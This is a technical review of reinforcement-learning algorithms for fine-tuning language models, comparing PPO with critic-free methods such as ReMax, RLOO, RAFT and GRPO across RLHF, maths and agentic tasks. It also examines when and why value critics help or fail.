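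Training Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues with ReMax produced about the same reward as training it with PPO. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the supervised model's on 805 prompts, and preferred ReMax's 81.4% of the time and PPO's 78.3%. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it.

Here, "enough" means the same quality with less memory and tuning. Removing the critic saved ReMax about 46% of GPU memory and cut training time from 2.9 hours to 1.8. ReMax also has no clipping range, GAE parameter, critic learning rate or number of passes per batch to tune. Generating a second answer took less time in these runs than training a critic. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for GRPO, which needs less memory than PPO but spends more time generating answers.

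ReMax didn't avoid overoptimization. Li and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B, a stronger model, on three sets of prompts. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training prompts | UltraFeedback | LMSYS-Chat | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
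| 40,000 | 93.1% | 92.9% | 92.8% |

With 40,000 prompts, almost all of the improvement had disappeared. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but there was a drop with all three sets of prompts. A policy can apparently exploit a reward model's errors even when it is trained without a critic or clipping.

### The argument against PPO's extra machinery

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO's extra components make results worse in RLHF. Part of their case is that RLHF starts from a strong policy. In a supervised Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of an answer, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

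This makes wild updates less likely, but whole answers can still vary a lot. If the top token has a 60% chance at each of 60 steps, the chance of sampling it every time is about one in 20 trillion. Different answers to a prompt can still earn very different rewards, which fits Li's finding that plain REINFORCE was unstable. Both papers use a baseline to reduce this noise. A baseline adds no bias, while GAE with λ below 1 adds some. Ahmadian's team argues that this bias isn't worth accepting when the starting policy is already good.

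They also argue that treating each token as a separate action has little use in RLHF. The reward model scores only the finished answer, and nothing random happens during generation apart from the policy's own choices, so the whole answer can count as one action with one reward. In the three-token example from the first section, the total reward after the KL penalty was 0.96. With a baseline of 0.50, REINFORCE gives every token an advantage of 0.46, while a critic with λ = 1 gives the tokens 0.46, 0.28 and 0.37. Treating the whole output as one action fits summarisation better than WebGPT's browsing, where search results and web pages arrive between the model's actions.

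Chu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GPG*, later made the same argument about a strong starting policy for models trained to reason.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues with PPO's λ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lower values rely more on the critic's intermediate predictions, and the reward fell with each decrease. This is good evidence that their critic's intermediate predictions did more harm than good, but it may not hold for every critic, because a more accurate one would introduce less bias.

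They then removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, and training went about as well as before. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. With λ = 1, also removing the probability ratio, if anything, slightly improved performance.

However, they took only two gradient steps per batch, and clipping never affects the first. Stiennon's and Nakano's teams took more steps per batch, which gave the policy more chances to move away from π_old, so the 5% figure may not apply to their projects.

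### What the win rates show

The main comparison used the open model Pythia-6.9B for Reddit summaries and dialogue, and Llama-7B for dialogue only. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones, and the dialogue replies against those people had preferred in Anthropic's data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. It includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

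| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE at each token, with a critic as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
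| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four answers per prompt beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points. The test used 1,000 prompts, so one standard error is about 1.5 points, and these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

The intermediate methods help show where the gaps come from. On Llama dialogue, keeping the critic but using it only as a baseline closes 20.3 of the 32.1 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average closes another 3, and using several answers per prompt closes the rest. On summaries, most of the gain comes from using several answers per prompt.

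RLOO with k = 4 also learned from more answers per prompt than PPO did. The moving-average version is a fairer comparison because, like PPO, it used one answer at a time. It beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points, but the smallest lead is only about one and a half standard errors. So the evidence that PPO is a worse algorithm, and not just one that had less data per prompt, comes mostly from the dialogue results.

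### Was PPO a fair opponent?

PPO lost most heavily on Llama dialogue, where its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 47.2 for REINFORCE with a moving average. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." RLOO's reply also explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 was instructed to choose the more helpful response, so a one-line reply was at a disadvantage.

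Short replies are an odd result for PPO, which made summaries longer in both Stiennon's project and the 2024 reproduction by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues. The reproduction's best PPO model was about the same size as Ahmadian's and won nearly 80% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 67.6% for Ahmadian's PPO. The figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-3.5 judged the reproduction's model and GPT-4 judged Ahmadian's, but they suggest that good PPO training can reach roughly RLOO's level on this task.

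Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and three for RLOO and RAFT. They used 10⁻⁶ for every method. That was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have worked better, and leaving it out would have most hurt a method that is sensitive to its learning rate. They don't report a search over PPO's other settings.

The ReMax results make the dialogue figures look even stranger. Li's team used the same dialogue data and a similar model, and their PPO model did 10 points better than DPO, while Ahmadian's did 30 points worse. The two teams used different test prompts and compared their models with different opponents, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. More likely, Ahmadian's PPO run on Llama went badly.

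RAFT's results support the same conclusion, since RAFT beat PPO in all three settings. AlpacaFarm had found PPO clearly better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but the two results don't strictly conflict. RAFT samples new answers from the current policy as training proceeds, which gives it an advantage over a single round of fine-tuning.

An independent comparison found almost no difference between PPO and ReMax, a simpler method, but it did not test RLOO. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) trained two models on the Reddit summaries and measured how often they beat the supervised model.

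| | Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 as judge | Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 as judge | Pythia-2.8B, reward model as judge | Llama-2-7B, reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 70.4% | 68.4% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| ReMax | 71.2% | 67.9% | 62.7% | 69.6% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO and ReMax scored within a point of each other. Reward model scores were slightly higher with PPO for one model and with ReMax for the other. The paper's contribution is an extra procedure that works with either algorithm, so there was little reason to tune one more carefully than the other. That procedure raised win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by 4 to 10 points, much more than switching algorithms did.

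Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgements or study overoptimization, which limits their results for every method. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the highest reward on the test prompts. The win rates mostly rose with reward, so overoptimization probably wasn't severe, but the results don't show what would happen if RLOO trained for longer. An algorithm that raises the reward faster may also start exploiting the reward model's errors sooner, as ReMax may have done with 40,000 prompts.

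The evidence supports the claim that REINFORCE with a good baseline can match a competent PPO run in RLHF, with fewer computing resources and fewer settings to get wrong. The paper's stronger claim, that REINFORCE beats well-tuned PPO by 10 points or more, rests on PPO runs that probably weren't well tuned.

### RLOO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RLOO and RAFT both sample several answers per prompt, but RAFT trains only on the best one. With the same number of answers, RLOO won more comparisons in all three settings. On average, RLOO with two answers won 61.3% of comparisons, while RAFT with four won 59.5%.

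Given two answers, RLOO raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, each with a weight of half the gap between their rewards, so it changes little when the rewards are almost the same. RAFT, in contrast, trains on the higher-scoring answer with full weight, even if its reward is only 0.01 higher.

This should make RAFT more sensitive to errors in the scores, and Ahmadian and colleagues tested that by adding random noise to the rewards. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3 or 5 points, the true reward fell much more for RAFT than for RLOO. If one answer is truly one point better than another and each score gets noise with a standard deviation of 3, RAFT will choose the better answer only 59% of the time. RLOO's individual updates also become much noisier, but the noise averages to zero, so the average update doesn't change.

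That advantage depends on the noise being independent each time, but a real reward model's errors aren't independent. The test shows that RLOO copes well with random noise in the score, but doesn't show that it resists bias.

The team also varied the weight of the KL penalty, β, on Pythia dialogue with two answers per prompt. At β = 0.1, RLOO and RAFT moved equally far from the supervised model, but RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved farther from the supervised model. RAFT trains on the top-ranked answer at full strength, so the penalty can affect it only by changing which answer ranks first. RLOO's updates also reflect the size of the penalties.

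The RAFT results are perhaps the study's most relevant results for the early experiments, because WebGPT didn't compare PPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In Ahmadian's runs, RAFT, which repeats this kind of fine-tuning, beat a weak PPO baseline but lost to another reinforcement-learning method that used the same samples. PPO's defeats in those runs don't mean that reinforcement learning in general has nothing to add to rejection sampling.

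### Right-or-wrong rewards

*Follow the Winners* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards critic-free methods such as GRPO and RLOO, but their popularity is weak evidence that they work better. GRPO became a default because DeepSeek had used it successfully to train its reasoning model R1, and Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, complain that many projects adopted it without justification.

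Xiong's team compared several algorithms on mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every algorithm, including PPO, so this is a fairer test of PPO than Ahmadian's. Their version of REINFORCE had clipping but no baseline. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

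| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ (with probability ratios and clipping) | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO, which has no critic, beat PPO on both models, by 3.8 and 1.5 points. REINFORCE without a baseline beat PPO on one model and lost on the other. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning was nearly as good as GRPO once it used probability ratios and clipping. "Enough" here means similar accuracy on problems with an answer key. The rewards came from checking the final answer, so the experiment doesn't test how the methods behave with a reward model trained on human preferences.

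Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE to prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all those answers but has no correct one to learn from. GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, as RLOO would. Removing such prompts from REINFORCE's training raised the reward markedly, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added little. The team's own method, Reinforce-Rej, also removes prompts on which every answer was right.

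One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also subtracted each prompt's mean reward from the rewards in plain REINFORCE, which gives RLOO's advantages up to a constant factor. This also makes the advantage zero when every answer is wrong, yet it didn't raise the reward, and the policy moved farther from its starting point. GRPO differs from that version mainly in dividing by the standard deviation, which supposedly matters little. GRPO worked well, but the paper doesn't resolve this conflict, so the reason is less clear.

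Training only on correct answers also had a drawback. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Training on wrong answers seems to help keep the policy's outputs varied. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 made entropy more stable and improved RAFT++'s performance late in training.

Clipping mattered more than it had in Ahmadian's experiments. RAFT with probability ratios but no clipping did worse than the basic version, which had neither. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a few very large ratios can do serious damage even if clipping is rarely needed. An unclipped ratio multiplies a token's gradient, so once a token in a correct answer has become more likely, the next step on the same batch pushes its probability up harder. Training on wrong answers might have counteracted this,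 but RAFT never does so. On these mathematics problems, a group of sampled answers could replace PPO's critic, but clipping was still useful.

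## When is PPO's critic worth its cost?

In Xiong's maths experiments, replacing PPO's critic with groups of sampled answers did not reduce performance. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory and computation needed for training updates. Such a critic is worth using only if it improves the policy more than the same resources would elsewhere, for example by sampling more answers.

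### Noise shrinks with batch size, but bias doesn't

A good critic reduces the noise in the policy gradient, and so does a larger batch of attempts. When GAE's λ is below 1, systematic errors in the critic's predictions bias the gradient, and a larger batch can't remove that bias. At λ = 1, the critic's errors add only noise.

Wei and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula. They looked only at the gradient's direction, because optimisers such as Adam largely ignore its length. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between a batch's gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of B attempts, its expected value is approximately

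$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The alignment, c, is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, so an unbiased method has c = 1. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of the gradient from a single attempt, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The formula follows because noise averages to zero along the true direction but makes the gradient longer. In a batch of B attempts, noise multiplies the gradient's expected squared length by 1 + ν/B, so a smaller share of the gradient points in the true direction.

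As an invented example, suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400.

| Attempts per batch | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO is better with small batches because its gradient is less noisy, but it can never exceed 0.8. The two methods cross where

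$$B = \frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2} = \frac{0.64\times 400 - 100}{1 - 0.64} \approx 433$$

If PPO relied less on its critic, it might have c = 0.95 and ν = 200. It would then do slightly worse at 64 attempts, with a cosine of 0.47, but GRPO wouldn't catch up until about 1,650 attempts.

Longer tasks should also delay the crossover. Each action adds a random term to the gradient, and the final reward multiplies every term. Wei and colleagues prove that, when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, an upper bound on the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. If a longer task multiplied both methods' noise scales by ten, the crossover in the example would move to about 4,330 attempts.

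A group baseline has a cost of its own, because sampling several answers per prompt leaves room for fewer prompts in the batch. Choi and colleagues show that with B answers in total, m of them for each prompt, and an equally good baseline in every case, the gradient's variance is

$$\frac{V_{\mathrm{within}} + m\,V_{\mathrm{between}}}{B}$$

where the two terms are the variance among answers to one prompt and the variance among prompts. If these were 3 and 1, eight answers per prompt would give 2.75 times the variance of one answer per prompt. PPO's critic supplies a baseline from a single answer, which avoids the problem.

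Choi and colleagues also found a way to get a baseline with less compute. They fitted a small linear model to predict a prompt's average reward from internal activations that the policy already computes. To keep the gradient unbiased, they sampled two answers and took each one's baseline from the activations for the other. Their method outperformed DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, in training on six kinds of task. But it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't replace a critic for identifying which steps were good.

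### The comparison across batch sizes

Wei and colleagues tested their account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In the two simulated control tasks, a small network swung up a pendulum or made the HalfCheetah figure run, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on school and competition maths, with one answer of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks in a computer terminal in up to 64 turns. The language models received a reward only at the end, from an answer check or hidden tests.

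PPO and GRPO used the same rule for updating the policy, so the runs compared their advantage estimates, not PPO's clipping. The team also varied how much PPO relied on its critic by adjusting λ to the length of each attempt. For the first token of a long answer, the actual reward had a weight of about 0.005% with heavy reliance on the critic, 14% with medium reliance and 51% with light reliance. The table gives average test scores as percentages.

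| Task and attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, medium | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
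| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches on both tasks. In maths, GRPO overtook the heavy-reliance version of PPO at 1,024 answers per update and matched the other two versions. On the terminal tasks, PPO's lead was larger, up to 5.9 points, and GRPO needed 2,048 attempts per update to catch up.

The control tasks isolated the effect of episode length better, because the team could change the number of actions and nothing else. On the pendulum, GRPO beat heavy-reliance PPO at every batch size when episodes had 5 actions. With 25 actions, GRPO needed a batch size of 256 to beat it, and with 200 actions it needed 65,536. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the medium and light versions of PPO still beat GRPO at the largest batch size.

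To see whether noise and bias explained these results, Wei's team estimated the true gradient in the control tasks from about two million attempts. The cosine formula closely predicted the accuracy of smaller batches, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah. In that task, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower at 66 of 90 checkpoints. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. The team didn't make these measurements for the language models, so the explanation is less certain for them.

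The control runs also suggest that most of a critic's value can come from its use as a baseline. PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of the light-reliance version at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the finding by Ahmadian and colleagues that λ = 1 worked best for RLHF. PPO with λ = 1 still uses a critic, so this doesn't mean that a critic is useless.

A critic can also save more computation than it uses. On the terminal tasks, medium-reliance PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO's figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for training the critic beforehand. Even if a team did only one run and included that training, PPO would use less than half as much computation as GRPO. At 2,048 attempts per update, the advantage reversed, and GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

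These critics had two advantages over those in the early RLHF projects. Wei's team trained them to predict rewards before the policy started learning, and gave them information hidden from the policy. In maths, they received the reference answer and a solution, and on the terminal tasks they received the grading tests and the target state. By contrast, Stiennon's critic started as a copy of the reward model, and WebGPT's open-ended questions had no single correct answer to give a critic.

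The hidden information seems to have mattered little in maths. Critics without it came within 0.3 points of those with it on the test average, even though they were much worse at predicting rewards near the end of an answer. Wei's team didn't repeat that check on the terminal tasks and trained only one model per setting there. The language-model runs had no KL penalty or learned reward model, so they are not a direct test of RLHF.

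### Why critics fail on long answers

PPO often collapsed when researchers first used it to train models that reason at length. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traced the failure to initializing the critic from the reward model and setting λ to 0.95, both practices carried over from RLHF.

A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. Used as a critic, it therefore predicts more reward as an answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is improving. These increases give tokens false credit, and early tokens get more of it than late ones. Whitening the advantages doesn't remove this difference. In Yuan's runs, the model being trained began writing much shorter answers and lost the long reasoning it needed for hard problems.

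The usual λ of 0.95 makes it harder for the critic to recover. The critic's training targets also come from GAE, and the final reward's weight in them falls by 5% with each token of distance from the end of the answer. At 100 tokens from the end, the weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the critic's targets for the early part come almost entirely from its own predictions.

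Yuan's team trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy before starting PPO, and always trained it on the actual reward, with λ = 1. The policy could keep a lower λ. With the corrected critic, a λ of 0.99 for the policy gave 41.9% on competition maths problems, compared with 29.4% for λ = 1. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite, plausibly because relying on a critic's intermediate predictions helps only when they are reasonably accurate.

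Yue, Yuan and colleagues, also at ByteDance, added five more changes in *VAPO* (2025), including the rule for adjusting λ to length that Wei's team later used. Pretraining the critic mattered most. Without it, the score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, fell from 60% to 11%. VAPO's setting for λ relied on the critic even more than Wei's heavy version. VAPO still beat DAPO, the critic-free method, although some of its changes didn't involve the critic.

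Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, instead blame the instability on large, noisy policy updates. Their runs failed when they took 2 to 16 gradient steps on each batch, but trained steadily for hundreds of steps when they took only one per batch. With a single step per batch, PPO's clipping never takes effect, so this recipe is close to REINFORCE with a critic as the baseline.

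Their critic also needed a lot of training. Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The critic's explained variance rose from −32 at the start to about 0.55 after 800 steps. At −32, a critic's errors have 33 times the variance of the rewards, so using no critic would be much better. The two explanations are compatible because a bad early critic does more damage when each batch changes the policy a lot.

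### Critics that miss the turning points

Even a trained critic may be poor at judging individual steps. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped a model at different points in its answers and had it finish from each point 128 to 256 times to get a good estimate of its chance of success from there. That chance often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. They call this value flattening.

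Part of the cause is that every token in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. If v̄ is the average of the critic's predictions v_1 to v_T over the answer's T tokens, its loss, which is the average squared error, splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (R-\bar v)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T)$$

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within an answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem until a mistake halfway through its answer cuts the chance to 10%, and the answer turns out wrong. A critic that predicts 0.5 and then 0.1 has a loss of 0.13, while one that predicts 0.3 throughout has a loss of 0.09. Over enough answers, the accurate critic would have the lower average loss, because some answers with the mistake would still succeed and some without it would fail. But the critic learns from a limited number of answers, and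 neighbouring tokens add little information because they share almost all of their context.

The remedy was to train the critic at three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth near the end of long answers. Choosing three points at random did no better than training on every token, so using fewer points isn't enough alone.

*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces PPO's ordinary critic, which outputs one number and is trained to reduce its squared error, with a categorical critic. The categorical critic is trained as a classifier to spread probability over 101 possible values, and PPO uses the mean of that distribution. The ordinary critic overestimated the value of attempts that were likely to fail. On AIME 2024 problems, it gave wrong answers an average advantage of −0.60 and correct ones only +0.23, while with the categorical critic both averages were about 0.46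 in magnitude. These runs used λ = 1, so the better predictions should have helped by reducing noise, not bias.

A third approach has the critic do more computation before it gives a score. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were hardly more accurate. They argue that judging a half-finished solution can take more steps of computation than a network performs in one pass. Their generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It identified the better of two possible next steps 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic and 50% for guessing. However, each training iteration used about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO.

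The table compares the repaired critics with each team's baselines, using average maths scores in per cent. The teams used different models and tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Change to the critic | PPO baseline | No critic | Repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Pretraining, and training on the actual reward | 5.6 | 35.8 (GRPO) | 41.9 |
| *VAPO* | The same, plus λ adjusted to length and four other changes | 5 | 50 (DAPO) | 60 |
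| Li and colleagues, 4B model | Training at a few points per answer | 37.6 | 39.3 (GRPO) | 45.6 |
| *Start Classifying*, 7B model | Predicting a distribution | 15.9 | 16.0 (DAPO) | 18.7 |
| Shan and colleagues | Reasoning before scoring | 50.4 (pretrained critic) | 50.2 (GRPO) | 51.9 |

Every repaired critic beat the critic-free method in its row, which is good evidence that critics can be useful. But each team tested its own method, and the largest gains came where ordinary PPO had collapsed. When Shan's team started from PPO with a pretrained critic, the gain was only 1.5 points. Sparse training of the critic also helped less with an 8-billion-parameter model, raising the score from 48.5% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues point out that such comparisons usually use a single batch size, so they can't show whether a critic's lead would hold with larger batches.

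### Would a better critic have helped the early projects?

No early team trained the same model with and without a critic, so applying these results to their projects is inference.

A critic probably had least to offer in summarisation and single-reply dialogue. In Wei's maths runs, the best PPO version led GRPO by only 0.8 points with 256 answers per update, and the lead had disappeared by 1,024. Those answers could be thousands of tokens long. A summary of about 48 tokens involves far fewer decisions, so a group baseline should match the critic with fewer answers per update, perhaps a few hundred. If the critic also starts as a copy of the reward model, it may do more harm than good at first. Ahmadian and colleagues' strong results with RLOO on such tasks fit this explanation.

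WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions before receiving a single score, so it was closer to Wei's terminal tasks, where critics helped most, than to summarisation. Each attempt also took a lot of resources, which made it more valuable to learn as much as possible from each one.

Ahmadian's argument for treating the whole output as one action applies least well to WebGPT, because the search results also affected how each attempt went. Suppose the expected score is 0.5 when the model starts on a question. Its searches find little, so the expected score falls to −0.2, but it writes a good answer from poor material and scores 0. With a single baseline of 0.5, every token gets an advantage of −0.5, and training discourages the good writing along with the bad searches. With an accurate critic and λ = 1, the browsing before the drop still gets −0.5, but the writing gets +0.2.

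WebGPT wrote 16 answers per browsing session. Their rewards could have supplied a baseline for the writing, so a critic could help most with the browsing.

A critic alone wouldn't have been enough, though. Nakano and colleagues applied a λ of 0.95 per browser command, so in a session with 100 browsing actions, the final score had a weight of only 0.6% in the first action's advantage. With 30 actions, the weight was about 21%. In long sessions, what the policy learned about its first searches depended almost entirely on the critic's later predictions. If those were as flat or badly calibrated as the ones researchers have measured since, PPO may have learned little about how to search. Pretraining the critic on the supervised model's browsing sessions and using a higher λ might have helped.

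The closest recent test is encouraging but inconclusive. *Start Classifying* also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with a search tool. The model averaged 43.6% accuracy with DAPO, 44.9% with ordinary PPO and 47.1% with the categorical critic. But Search-R1, the earlier project that introduced the set-up, found that GRPO beat PPO, 39.6% to 38.5%. An ordinary critic may therefore add little on search tasks, and the benefit may depend on how well the critic is trained.
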